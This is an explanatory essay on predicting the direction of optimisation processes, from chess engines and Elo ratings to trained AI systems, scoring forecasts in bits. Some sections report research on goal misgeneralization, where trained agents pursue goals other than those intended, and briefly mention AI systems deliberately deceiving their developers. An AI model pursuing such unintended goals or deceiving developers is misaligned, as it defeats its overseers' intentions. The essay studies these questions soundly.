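# Predicting where an optimisation process is heading without predicting what it will produce

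## The distinction and the words needed to state it

An optimisation process is one that tends to reach outcomes ranking high on some measure, from many starting points and despite disturbances. A chess player trying to win is one example. Natural selection, competition between firms and the training of an artificial intelligence (AI) system are others, though people argue about how well each fits. Observers can often predict what kind of outcome such a process will reach with little idea of which particular outcome it will be or what steps will lead there. Such predictions are useful in arguments about AI, where people try to predict what systems more capable than themselves will do.

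Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, illustrates the distinction with a car ride in which a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot tell which way the friend will go at each junction, but he is sure before they set off that they will arrive. He would be just as sure if the friend's house were in another part of the city and every turn were different. In ordinary prediction, such as forecasting the positions of the planets, an astronomer starts from where they are now and runs a model forward step by step. Some problems allow a short cut. If a coin turns over once a minute, a simple rule gives its face after a hundred minutes, but the same rule also gives its face at every minute in between. The passenger's model gives the destination but none of the turns, and it does not need the starting point.

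The forecast does depend on some facts about the friend. The friend must want the passenger to make the flight, plan well enough to get him there, and know the city. The passenger can know that the friend knows the city without knowing any of its streets himself. If any of the three conditions fails, the forecast is no longer justified. If the passenger is wrong about what the friend wants, the opposite of his forecast may happen, because a friend who wanted him to miss the flight could use the same skill to make sure he did.

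In everyday speech, "the outcome" can refer to several different things. The *criterion* is the measure by which a process selects or ranks outcomes, in this case whether the passenger reaches the terminal before the flight closes. The *target* is the set of outcomes toward which the process tends, which here includes every timely arrival, at any door and any minute. The *path* is the sequence of turns. The *result* is the one arrival that actually happens, say at the third door at 9.42. A passenger who expects to get there in time is making a *forecast of direction*, a prediction that the result will lie in, or move toward, a stated class of outcomes. Predicting an arrival at the third door at 9.42 would be a *forecast of the result*.

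In the car example, one timely arrival is as good as another, so the passenger's ignorance is nearly all about the path. Yudkowsky also mentions natural selection, where the observer is ignorant of the result itself, since nobody can predict the exact form of the next organism that a biologist will find.

### What makes something an optimisation process

The idea is older than computing. William James (1890), in *The Principles of Psychology*, compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it forever and never go round it, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it. Romeo's end is fixed and he changes his path as much as he has to, whereas the filings follow a fixed path that may or may not reach the end. James took this ability to change path to reach a fixed end to be the mark of a mind. Later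 philosophers used the same test without tying it to a mind. Fermín Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, draws on work going back to the 1940s and describes goal-directed systems by their persistence (they hold a course toward the goal despite disturbances) and their plasticity (they change course to compensate for disturbances). The description fits both a cheetah chasing a gazelle and a white blood cell chasing a bacterium.

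Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system in purely physical terms. It is a system that tends to evolve from any of a broad set of starting configurations toward a smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it along the way. The simplest case is a ball in a valley, which rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if it is pushed on the way down. Some changes would prevent this, such as carving the ball into a cube. A table of moving billiard balls does not meet the definition, because shifting one ball by a few inches will probably leave them all somewhere quite different. Nor does a satellite, because it follows a new orbit after a nudge. A capped bottle of water also fails, because the cap only keeps in water that was already there, and a drop placed outside has no tendency to go back.

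Flint then adds a robot to the valley, with the job of getting the ball to the bottom. A barrier across the slope will stop the ball alone, much as the card stops the filings, but a good enough robot will lift the ball over. On this view, optimisation comes in degrees, depending on how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how large they can be. The robot also adds a new weakness, since flipping one sign in its code may make it move the ball to the highest point just as persistently, while no change that small would redirect a ball on its own.

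Two more of Flint's cases show why target and result need separate words. A program that finds the square root of two by repeated correction will arrive at the same number even if someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through. Its target has only one member, so anyone who can forecast the direction can also forecast the result. If someone cuts some branches off a tree, it still grows to full size, but with a different shape. The cutting changes the result but not the target. Forecasting the direction differs from forecasting the result only when the target has many members, as the tree's does.

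One objection is that this idea is not new. Mathematicians who study dynamical systems already use the word attractor for a set of states toward which a system tends from a range of starting conditions, and to which it returns after small pushes. Flint acknowledges the connection in the essay. The research group Dovetail also accepts, on its wiki page *Defining optimization*, that attractors are optimisers, and treats agents as the more interesting class of them. The same page reports that there is no accepted formal definition yet. The objection does not undermine forecasts of direction, since an attractor is what makes them come true. But the definition of an attractor does not explain how an observer could know that one is there. This is easy with the ball. One reader, replying to *Belief in Intelligence*, remarked that people who predict where a pinball will end up are really following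 it down step by step until it can go no further, too quickly to notice that they are doing so. Nobody can trace the driver's steps in this way. The passenger relies instead on beliefs about what the friend wants and is able to do, which can go wrong in ways that beliefs about gravity do not.

Another objection is that the definition leaves out learning. A ball rolls to the bottom of whichever valley it is in, whereas a capable agent can reach its goal in many different surroundings because it can learn which ones it is in. Ignoring this difference puts AI systems in the same class as epidemics and runaway global warming, which need very different remedies. The objection seems right about agents, and Flint does treat them as a narrower class than optimising systems. For forecasting, learning mainly affects the range of surroundings a forecast can cover. The passenger's forecast might well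 hold in a city the friend had never visited, if the friend had a map and some time. A forecast about a process that learns can therefore extend to surroundings nobody has examined, but the further it extends, the more it depends on being right about what the process is steering toward.

One could add almost anything to the ball and the tree as my examples of things without minds. This is a more serious difficulty for forecasting than either complaint, because wherever a system ends up, someone can say afterwards that it was heading there.

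Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that a rock can seem to have the goal of rolling down a hill, and a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can seem to have the goal of 20 degrees. They argue that judging whether a system has a goal requires first choosing a standard for what counts as one, and that this choice is arbitrary. A forecaster doesn't need to settle whether it is arbitrary, but must name the criterion before the result is known and justify it on grounds other than the result. The forecast must also specify the range of starting points and disturbances it covers, and a class of outcomes narrow enough that the process could miss it.

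A target set works well when the goal is to reach an airport, but less well when the goal is to make money, because, as Flint notes, a bank balance has no upper bound. A criterion that ranks outcomes is therefore also useful. We can then forecast direction by predicting that the outcome will move up the ranking, without predicting where it will stop.

Nothing so far depends on what happens inside the process. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition, under which a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The ball does not meet this definition. A forecast concerns outcomes rather than mechanisms, so the looser definition is enough to say what a forecast is, though evidence about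 the mechanism may still be the best evidence for making one.

### Training and the system that training produces

In arguments about AI, the distinction applies to both training and the trained system. To train a modern AI system, developers choose a score, called the *training objective*, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters (the numbers that govern its behaviour) in small steps that improve the score. Training is therefore an optimisation process whose result is a system. That system may also be an optimisation process, whose result is a state of the world, such as a won game or a repaired program. The system's *acquired goal* is what it actually steers toward.

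Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, which is what training shaped it to do, from its goal, which is what it optimises for, if it optimises for anything. Every AI system has a purpose in this sense, but a network that sorts photographs generally has no goal. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), training might still produce a system with a goal, because a model that must give good outputs for a wide variety of inputs can do better by searching for an answer, for instance by planning, than by memorising an answer for each situation. This could happen even in a model that learns only to predict the next word of a text. The model's goal may differ from the training objective, because the two have to agree only on the training data.

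A small invented example from Hubinger and colleagues shows what follows. An agent learns to find its way through mazes, earning 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and all the doors in the training mazes happen to be red. On those mazes "reach a door" and "reach something red" give the same score every time. Selection by score therefore cannot separate an agent that steers toward doors from one that steers toward red things. The vocabulary of the car ride carries over, once for each level:

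| | Drive to the airport | Training the maze agent | The trained agent in a maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Arriving before the flight closes | Score for reaching doors in the training mazes | Reaching a door, or reaching something red |
| Target | Any timely arrival | Any agent that scores well in those mazes | Any position at a door, or at a red object |
| Path | The turns | The adjustments to the parameters | The agent's moves |
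| Result | One arrival | One particular agent | One final position |

Suppose the trained agent is then placed in a maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. It may go to a door, go with equal skill to a red object, or, if it learned only habits that fitted the training mazes, reach neither. "We know what it was trained for" is true in all three cases, but it does not imply "we know what it wants". A forecast that training would produce an agent with a high score on the training mazes would have been correct each time, however confident it was. It does not predict what the agent will do when the doors are blue, because the three agents differ only in ways that did not affect their training scores. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found the same split between what agents were trained for and what they pursued.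 Their agents had learned to fetch a coin from the end of a video-game level, but when the coin was placed elsewhere, they generally ignored it and ran to the end.

Being able to predict what an agent will do also doesn't tell you what its training rewarded. Someone who has watched the agent pass a dozen blue doors on its way to red objects can predict quite well where it will go next, but still not know whether its trainers rewarded reaching doors, red things, or something else that happened to be red.

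The passenger in the car knew what the friend wanted, but an observer of a trained system often knows only what the trainers rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the mathematical objectives used in training often capture only part of what developers intend. The developers' intention, the training objective and the acquired goal are three different things, and a forecast about any one of them needs its own justification.

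### Which prediction, and for what purpose

What someone needs to predict depends on how they will use the prediction. A passenger with a plane to catch needs to know whether the car will reach the airport in time, but not which route it will take. A cyclist beside the car at a junction needs to know only which way it will turn next. A relative waiting outside the terminal with the passenger's forgotten passport needs to know which door the car will stop at and when.

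Different decisions about AI systems also require different predictions. A company deciding whether to pay for another month of training wants to know whether the score will rise. A bank deciding whether to let the trained system move money wants to know what the system will steer toward in circumstances not included in training, and an engineer who has to block a particular misuse of the accounts may need to know the means it would use. People can easily justify one of these predictions and then draw a conclusion that requires another. So when someone claims to know where an optimisation process is heading, it needs to be clear whether the claim concerns the training score, the acquired goal, the means or the particular result, and whether the decision at hand depends on it.

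## Why an outcome can be easier to predict than the moves that lead to it

A poor chess player cannot guess a world champion's next move but can predict with some confidence that the champion will win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. To guess either player's next move, Yudkowsky would look for the best move he could find. He is not good enough at chess to tell their levels apart, so he would make the same guess for both, even though he believes Kasparov is the better player. That belief does affect his forecast of the final position, because he puts more probability on positions that are wins for Kasparov than on draws or wins for Mr. G. Kasparov could win in a vast number of positions, but many possible games would still prove the forecast wrong.

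*Vingean uncertainty* means being unsure of a more capable agent's actions while being confident of their outcome. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found that he could not write a story about a character far more intelligent than himself. Vinge thought the world would pass beyond human understanding once such minds existed. People who use the term draw the milder conclusion that we may be able to foresee where such a mind will end up without foreseeing what it will do.

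Predicting the outcome of a game can be far easier than predicting the moves. Suppose a weak player watches a strong chess program and tries to predict each of its moves. She sees the opponent's replies as the game goes on, and she has a 10 per cent chance of being right each time. Her chance of predicting forty moves in a row is one in 10^40.

To forecast the winner, she can use the players' ratings. In the system devised by Arpad Elo, a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

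1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players expect 0.5 each. According to the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), the 400 comes from a decision that a lead of 200 points should be worth about 75 per cent (the formula gives 76). A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. At 1,200 points the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.001), or 0.999, which could mean one loss in a thousand games or two draws. Course notes from the University at Buffalo put computers about 800 points above the best humans, and Magnus Carlsen more than 400 points above a typical international master, so 1,200 points roughly separates a top engine from a very strong human. The weak player is much further behind. Engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines, so nobody should take the third decimal place seriously, but there is no real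 doubt about who will win.

The winner of a game is easier to predict than the moves partly because predicting the winner requires much less detail. A game can end in a win, a loss or a draw, but there are astronomically many possible sequences of moves, and many of them lead to the same result. Similarly, the total of a thousand dice is easier to predict than the number on any one of them. But the difference in detail can't be the whole explanation, because we can make exactly the same predictions about two players' moves and opposite predictions about their results.

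### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Deep Blue was the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Suppose that before each of its moves you write down a probability for every legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players in every position. Yet you would expect Deep Blue to beat a good player and RandomBlue to lose to one. Yudkowsky described an earlier version of RandomBlue, built from his own guesses about Kasparov's moves, in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008).

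An invented position shows where the difference comes from. There are two possible moves, A and B, and one wins while the other loses. You cannot work out which one wins, but you think there is a 90 per cent chance that it is A. Deep Blue can work it out and will play the winning move, so you also give it a 90 per cent chance of playing A. RandomBlue plays A nine times in ten only because you gave A that probability.

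| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Your probability that it will play A | 90% | 90% |
| Your probability that it will win, before it moves | 100% | 82% |
| The same, after it plays A | 100% | 90% |
| The same, after it plays B | 100% | 10% |

The 82 per cent is the chance that RandomBlue plays A and A wins (0.9 × 0.9) plus the chance that it plays B and B wins (0.1 × 0.1). If a game contained forty such positions and a single mistake lost the game, RandomBlue would win with probability 0.82^40, about 1 in 2,800, while Deep Blue would win every time. Your probabilities for the moves don't capture this difference, which arises because Deep Blue's choice depends entirely on which move is good and RandomBlue's is random.

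It is coherent to predict who will win a chess game without predicting the moves, even though the rules are public and the moves settle the result. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain why, using the engine Stockfish 17, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Knowing the rules, they argue, does not mean knowing everything that follows from them, because you have not done the calculation and perhaps never could. So you can be uncertain about a fact of pure logic and still be confident that another player has got it right.

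An observer with unlimited computing power would know, for example, that B wins and would give Deep Blue a 100 per cent chance of playing it, so a RandomBlue built from those probabilities would play exactly like Deep Blue. One reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* proposed an intermediate case, a player that picks its moves using Kasparov's own probabilities for what Kasparov would do, and expected it to be extremely strong. The better the forecaster understands the game, the more closely the random copy's play matches the original player's.

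The table also shows why a surprising move means different things depending on who plays it. If Deep Blue plays B, you conclude that you were wrong about B, but if RandomBlue plays it, you learn only that it happened to pick an unlikely move, and you now expect it to lose. Unpredictable moves with a predictable result are not a sign of skill. As another reader pointed out, the moves of an opponent who plays at random are also unpredictable, and the more they surprise you, the surer you become that you will win.

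You also can't tell the players apart by watching which moves they choose. Both play B one time in ten, so seeing B is no evidence of which player you face. If you thought you were equally likely to face either one, you would put the chance that B wins at 55 per cent until you saw how the game went. To be confident that a surprising move is good, you need other evidence, such as a record of past wins or knowledge of how the program works.

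### The pinball objection

One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* was unimpressed by forecasts of this kind. Nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, so the reader asked, "Is gravity really such a genius?" Another reader replied that knowing the probability of each bounce is enough to predict where a pinball will end up, but to predict the outcome of Kasparov's game you also need to know that he is trying to win.

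RandomBlue turns this reply into a test. The test is whether you would still predict the same outcome if the process were replaced with random choices that follow your own step-by-step probabilities. A pinball that bounced left or right according to your probabilities would still reach the hole, so your forecast did not depend on assuming the ball had a goal. But if Kasparov's moves were chosen at random according to your probabilities, you would no longer expect him to win.

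Another reader thought this was ordinary, because every control system does it. If we set a thermostat to 20 degrees, we can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The reader is right, and the thermostat passes the test that the pinball fails. If the heater came on at random, with the probability we had assigned to each hour, it would overheat the room on mild days and leave it cold on frosty ones. The test shows whether a system's actions depend on what will reach the target, and a system doesn't need much intelligence for that. But a good weather forecast would let us predict when the heating comes on, whereas a chess player who can see the whole board still can't predict the engine's moves, because the engine is better at working out consequences.

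### A proof that a smarter system's actions are unpredictable

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know the system's final goals.

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
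3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The supposition in Yampolskiy's argument must be that a person can predict every decision, so refuting it shows only that some decisions, which may be rare, can't be predicted. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* discusses AlphaZero, a program DeepMind unveiled in 2017 that learned chess without studying human games. It rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts can usually see why the move it chose was a leading candidate. Someone who could predict nine in ten of its moves would not disprove Yampolskiy's conclusion, and might still lose because of the moves they failed to predict.

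The proof's step from predicting to deciding holds only for people who predict without a computer's help and in time to act. A deterministic engine always plays the same move in the same position, so someone with a copy can predict every move by running it. She can then play those moves herself, but that does not make her as smart as the engine unless we count her computer as part of her. If she worked through the program by hand, she would get the right move long after the game was over.

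The step from equal decisions to equal intelligence also requires the decisions to match in every domain. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives tic-tac-toe as an exception, since even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the game. An adult can play it as well as any superintelligence and still be less intelligent in other domains. This leaves a weaker claim, that an unaided person will fail to predict some of the decisions of a system that is better at making them. That seems true, though it is close to the definition of "better".

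Yampolskiy accepts that the proof does not rule out forecasts of direction. He writes that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible, and that the developers of Deep Blue could predict that it would try to win although they did not know its moves. He also describes work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by simple rules. For some of these automata, finding the detailed state requires running every step, but a simpler model predicts the large-scale pattern.

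Yampolskiy also suggests a less convincing rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the system and the person predicting it. Arbital notes that a system less competent than a human overall can still do things nobody expected, because it searches among possibilities that people handle badly. RandomBlue also surprises you exactly as often as Deep Blue does, even though it plays worse chess.

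### Competence and its limits

Any forecast based on an agent's goal, like the passenger's forecast about the drive to the airport, depends on what the goal is and how capable the agent is. The goal must also stay the same, and the agent must be able to steer its environment. A top engine playing an ordinary person meets these conditions so easily that it is hard to see how much each one matters.

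Knowing what a system is trying to achieve is not enough to predict the outcome when its competence is in doubt. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) recounts that Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost to it 3.5–2.5 in 1997. IBM's programmers knew before both matches that the machine was trying to win, but a forecast based only on that would have been wrong in 1996 and narrowly right in 1997.

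A player's skill makes a win predictable only if it is well above the opponent's. The Elo formula gives a player with a 100-point lead an expected score of only 0.64, and it gives equally rated players 0.5 each, however strong they are. When two superhuman engines are evenly matched, an observer can know that each is trying to win and still have no idea which one will. The observer can still very safely predict some things about both, such as that neither will lose a piece to a beginner's blunder.

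The game may also leave no room for greater skill. A perfect tic-tac-toe player will not beat a careful child, so we should predict only that it will not lose. Chess may have a similar limit on skill, not far above the best engines. If Stockfish 17 could score at least 25 per cent against any opponent, the Elo formula implies that no player could be rated more than about 200 points above it, according to course material from the University at Buffalo. In that case, we should be nearly certain that a superintelligence would beat a human at chess, but we could not expect it to score much more than 75 per cent against Stockfish.

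A handicap changes the environment instead of the players, and people have found its effects hard to predict. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and uses grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that a pawn is worth about 200 points. On these figures, AlphaZero without its queen should play like someone rated about 1,500. A grandmaster rated 2,500 should beat it easily, since the Elo formula gives AlphaZero an expected score of about 0.003.

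Matches against Leela Chess Zero, a free engine with versions that play at a handicap, have gone differently. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), Kaufman reports three matches by Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest grandmasters. With Leela missing its queen, Nakamura only drew a match of bullet games, with a minute or two per player. In slightly slower blitz games, he lost 14–2 when Leela gave up a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it gave up a rook. He had expected the extra rook to help him more than it did.

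Fast games favour the machine, so these results do not refute the forecast for slow chess. But in November 2025 nineteen strong players played Leela in Jerusalem with 90 minutes each, and most of them had an extra rook. The project's report, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), concluded that a master's win with that advantage, obvious for decades, was no longer guaranteed. By March 2026, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) had announced a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over thirty blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight.

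Handicaps hurt Leela, and with a large enough one it would surely lose. The forecast underestimated how large that handicap has to be. It subtracted a value for each missing piece from a rating Leela earned in equal games against other strong engines. Those engines can exploit an extra piece, while human players lose some of the advantage.

### Environments that nobody can predict

An agent may seem unable to steer what it cannot predict, and Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, tries to show that this limits the skill of any intelligence. He considers a ball bouncing between three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 cm, and at least L = 5 cm apart. If we are unsure where the ball is, each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least 2L/R, which is 5. Suppose the initial uncertainty is the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres. After twelve bounces it is at least 5^12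 times larger, or about 2.4 cm, and we can no longer say whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it. More intelligence would not help, since nobody can place the ball more accurately than the width of an atom.

The calculation is correct, but it applies to a ball that nobody touches. Heninger notes that good players catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps where its motion is regular. Readers on the forum LessWrong raised this in their replies to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. One pointed out that experts can keep a ball in play for days, so the limit on prediction puts no obvious limit on the score. They also argued that fast correction can make up for poor prediction, as it does in fusion reactors, where control systems contain a chaotic plasma by reacting before it drifts far. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) makes a more cautious version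 of the point about weather, which nobody can predict more than about ten days ahead. People can influence the weather to some extent, for example by seeding clouds, but they would have to adjust their efforts every day.

The replies seem right about pinball. They suggest that an outcome can be predictable even when the environment is unpredictable to an onlooker, and even to the agent, as long as the agent can keep correcting its course. Without correction, Heninger's result applies in full. If a player can launch the ball only once and can't intervene afterwards, knowing that she wants it to hit the left-hand disc on the fifteenth bounce doesn't help us predict whether it will.

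### Whether the target stays the same

In chess, the rules define winning, and an engine plays to win throughout the game. Other AI systems may have less stable goals. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no particular goal.

They gave models the same task many times, usually at least thirty, and split the errors into two parts:

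error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is C. If a model answers B every time, its error is entirely bias. If its answers are scattered over A, B and D, much of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It runs from 0, when all the mistakes are consistent, to 1, when none are. They measured it on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions, in 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini.

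The clearest finding is that the longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Longer reasoning tends to go with harder questions, which could have explained the result, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in attempts with longer than usual reasoning than in shorter ones, though both were about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results of the main experiment on reasoning length are also consistent with conclusions other than the paper's.

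Hägele and colleagues found mixed results about model size. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned where to go sooner than how to get there reliably. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

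In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blogger writing as RobertM objected that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure how much error there is. A system with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent even if it almost never failed. Yet a broken model would count as coherent if it gave the same answer to everything.

Suppose the chess engine from the start of this section wins each game with probability p and loses otherwise, and we score a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Its average squared distance from a perfect score is 1 − p, of which p(1 − p) is variance, so its error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is p. An engine that wins 999 games in 1,000 therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.999, even though we can predict with great confidence that it will win its next game. Accuracy fell on the questions that took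 longer, which on its own would lower error-incoherence, so this arithmetic does not explain away the finding about length. But a high error-incoherence is no reason to doubt that a system will reach its target.

A co-author of the paper replied to RobertM that "coherence" was a confusing word for what the team measured, which was whether errors are consistent from one attempt to the next. The co-author agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence, and promised revisions. RobertM had also complained that the paper ignores AI systems that deliberately deceive their developers. Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, answered that such a system would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, and so would count as bias.

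For someone forecasting direction, the study by Hägele and colleagues is most useful as a warning about long tasks, where small errors add up unless something corrects them. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. A system acting in the world often cannot do this, because it cannot take back an action and try again. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found a similar pattern across eleven families of models that use software tools. Successful attempts at a task tended to follow a common sequence of steps, and models that were able to do the task sometimes drifted gradually from that sequence and failed. To predict whether such a model will succeed on its next attempt, one therefore needs to know how often it drifts and whether it detects the drift in time to recover,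 as well as whether it has the right target and has succeeded before.

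## How much a forecast of direction says and how it can be tested

A forecast of direction can be informative even though it leaves out the path and often the exact result. Yudkowsky raises the suspicion in *Belief in Intelligence* that such a forecast is empty, but many possible games would disprove the forecast that Kasparov will win. A forecast is more informative when the class of outcomes it predicts is smaller, and when other people thought that class was less probable.

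### Optimisation power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how small a target a process has hit. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes by the process's criterion, and a way of measuring how much of the whole space any group of outcomes takes up. For a finite list, counting will do. The *optimisation power* of a result is then

−log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as the result ÷ total number of outcomes)

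and the unit is the bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is a quarter and the optimisation power is 2 bits. Each further bit halves the share, and a one-in-a-million result comes to about 20 bits. The number measures how surprising so good a result would be if nothing had been steering toward it.

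One reader objected that the formula ignores the number of attempts. A program that drew a million outcomes at random and kept the best would usually score about 20 bits, though its only skill is comparing outcomes. Yudkowsky told another reader that he wasn't trying to measure how hard a search is. Ignoring effort is acceptable for forecasting, because a forecast of direction concerns where the process ends up.

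Another reader had a better objection. If we know that any optimiser that might be at work would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that there was no optimiser, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. An outcome that is improbable by chance supports a forecast only if the forecast made it more probable than chance did. In chess, for example, a player who moves at random will hardly ever draw with a strong club player, but a draw would not support the claim that a top engine was playing.

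### Scoring two forecasts

Optimisation power measures a result, so we need a separate score for a forecast. We can divide the probability the forecast assigned to the actual result by the probability a rival forecast assigned to it, and take the base-2 logarithm. A score of one bit means the forecast assigned the result twice the probability that the rival did.

Suppose a process can end in any of 10,000 outcomes, and a rival forecaster who knows nothing about it gives each the same probability. Ann forecasts the direction by spreading 95 per cent of her probability evenly over a class of 100 outcomes and the other 5 per cent over the remaining 9,900. Ben forecasts the result by putting 30 per cent on a single outcome and spreading the other 70 per cent over the rest.

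If the result falls in Ann's class, she will have given that result a probability of 0.0095, 95 times the rival's (log₂ 95 ≈ 6.6). If Ben's outcome occurs, he will have given it 3,000 times the rival's probability.

| | Ann: 95% on a class of 100 | Ben: 30% on one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score if right | +6.6 bits | +11.6 bits |
| Score if wrong | −4.3 bits | −0.5 bits |
| Average, if the stated probability is accurate | +6.0 bits | +3.1 bits |

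Ben's correct forecasts are more impressive than Ann's, but he is right less than a third of the time. On average Ann's forecast is worth about twice as much, although she never says which outcome will occur. Ben's would be worth more than hers if he had good grounds for putting a little more than half his probability on his one outcome. Ann's forecast is still useful if she is somewhat overconfident. She averages 3.3 bits even if she is right only 70 per cent of the time, but below about 40 per cent she does worse than the rival who knows nothing.

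When a forecaster's evidence improves, it is usually better to narrow the class than to raise the confidence. If Ann raised her confidence from 95 to 99.9 per cent, she would gain less than a tenth of a bit more when right and lose about 10 bits, instead of 4.3, when wrong. If she could halve her class and stay at 95 per cent, she would gain one more bit when right, and her loss when wrong would barely increase.

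The sceptic is right that some forecasts are uninformative. Someone who puts 99 per cent on a class of 9,900 outcomes out of 10,000 will be right 99 times in 100 but gain nothing over the rival, whose even spread gives that class the same probability. A speaker on a Future of Life Institute podcast made a similar point about calibration, which means that events given a probability of, for example, 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. It is easy to be well calibrated by giving everything a 50 per cent chance, or precise by giving everything a very high or very low one, but it is hard to be both.

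Changing the rival can alter Ann's score as much as changing the class. If the rival had already put 90 per cent on her class, being right would gain her only 0.08 bits. The forecast "Stockfish will beat this amateur" gains almost nothing over a rival who knows that chess engines beat amateurs. If we ignore draws, it gains one bit over a rival who gives each player an even chance. After twenty wins in twenty games, it has gained twenty bits, because that rival gave the run of wins a probability of less than one in a million.

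### Targets chosen afterwards

These scores mean something only if Ann chose her class before she saw the result. Otherwise she could use what Dovetail's *Defining optimization* calls a "trivial optimization target", a function that gives 1 to what happened and 0 to everything else. Whichever of the 10,000 outcomes occurred would then count as the best possible and earn the full 13.3 bits. Dovetail doesn't think this seriously threatens attempts to define optimisation, but expects a good definition to deal with it.

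Yudkowsky asks how we know that no mind wanted the random-looking string of heads and tails produced by thirty coin flips. He answers by counting the bits needed to describe what happened. If we say that a powerful mind wanted this string, we raise its probability from one in 2^30 to nearly 1, which saves 30 bits. But it takes 30 bits to specify which of the 2^30 possible strings the mind wanted, so the description is no shorter overall. Yudkowsky would attribute a goal to a system only when this shortens the whole description, including the part that states the goal. He calls the net saving an "epistemic profit".

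The same correction applies to Ann. If the 10,000 outcomes divide into a hundred classes of 100 and she picks her class after seeing the result, we must subtract log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, for the choice, which cancels what she appeared to gain. If the process then runs again and ends in the same class, she gains 6.6 bits with nothing to subtract, because she chose the class before that run. So we can infer a system's target from its behaviour, as long as we test the inference against later behaviour.

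Even if a target passes this test, we may not need it to describe the process. Yudkowsky notes that if a coin always comes up heads, we can say just that, without adding that it wants to. He thinks it is useful to talk about optimisation when we can predict a narrow final outcome but can't predict the steps in detail, or what they will be after a disturbance.

When a forecast relies on both a goal and the skill to reach it, the forecaster has another way to rescue it afterwards, which is to revise either assumption. Suppose the friend's car ends up at a supermarket. The forecaster can say that the friend wanted groceries, or that he wanted to reach the airport and got lost. If the forecaster can adjust both the goal and the skill after the drive, no destination will count against the forecast, so he has to commit to both beforehand. Biologists face much the same complaint about their explanations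 of what a trait is for.

Besides fixing the class in advance, a forecaster should state what would count against the forecast and name a rival view that predicts something else. Forecasters often skip these steps. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined past attempts to predict ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them, because many of the forecasts were too imprecise to judge, few came with a stated confidence level, and most had no baseline for comparison.

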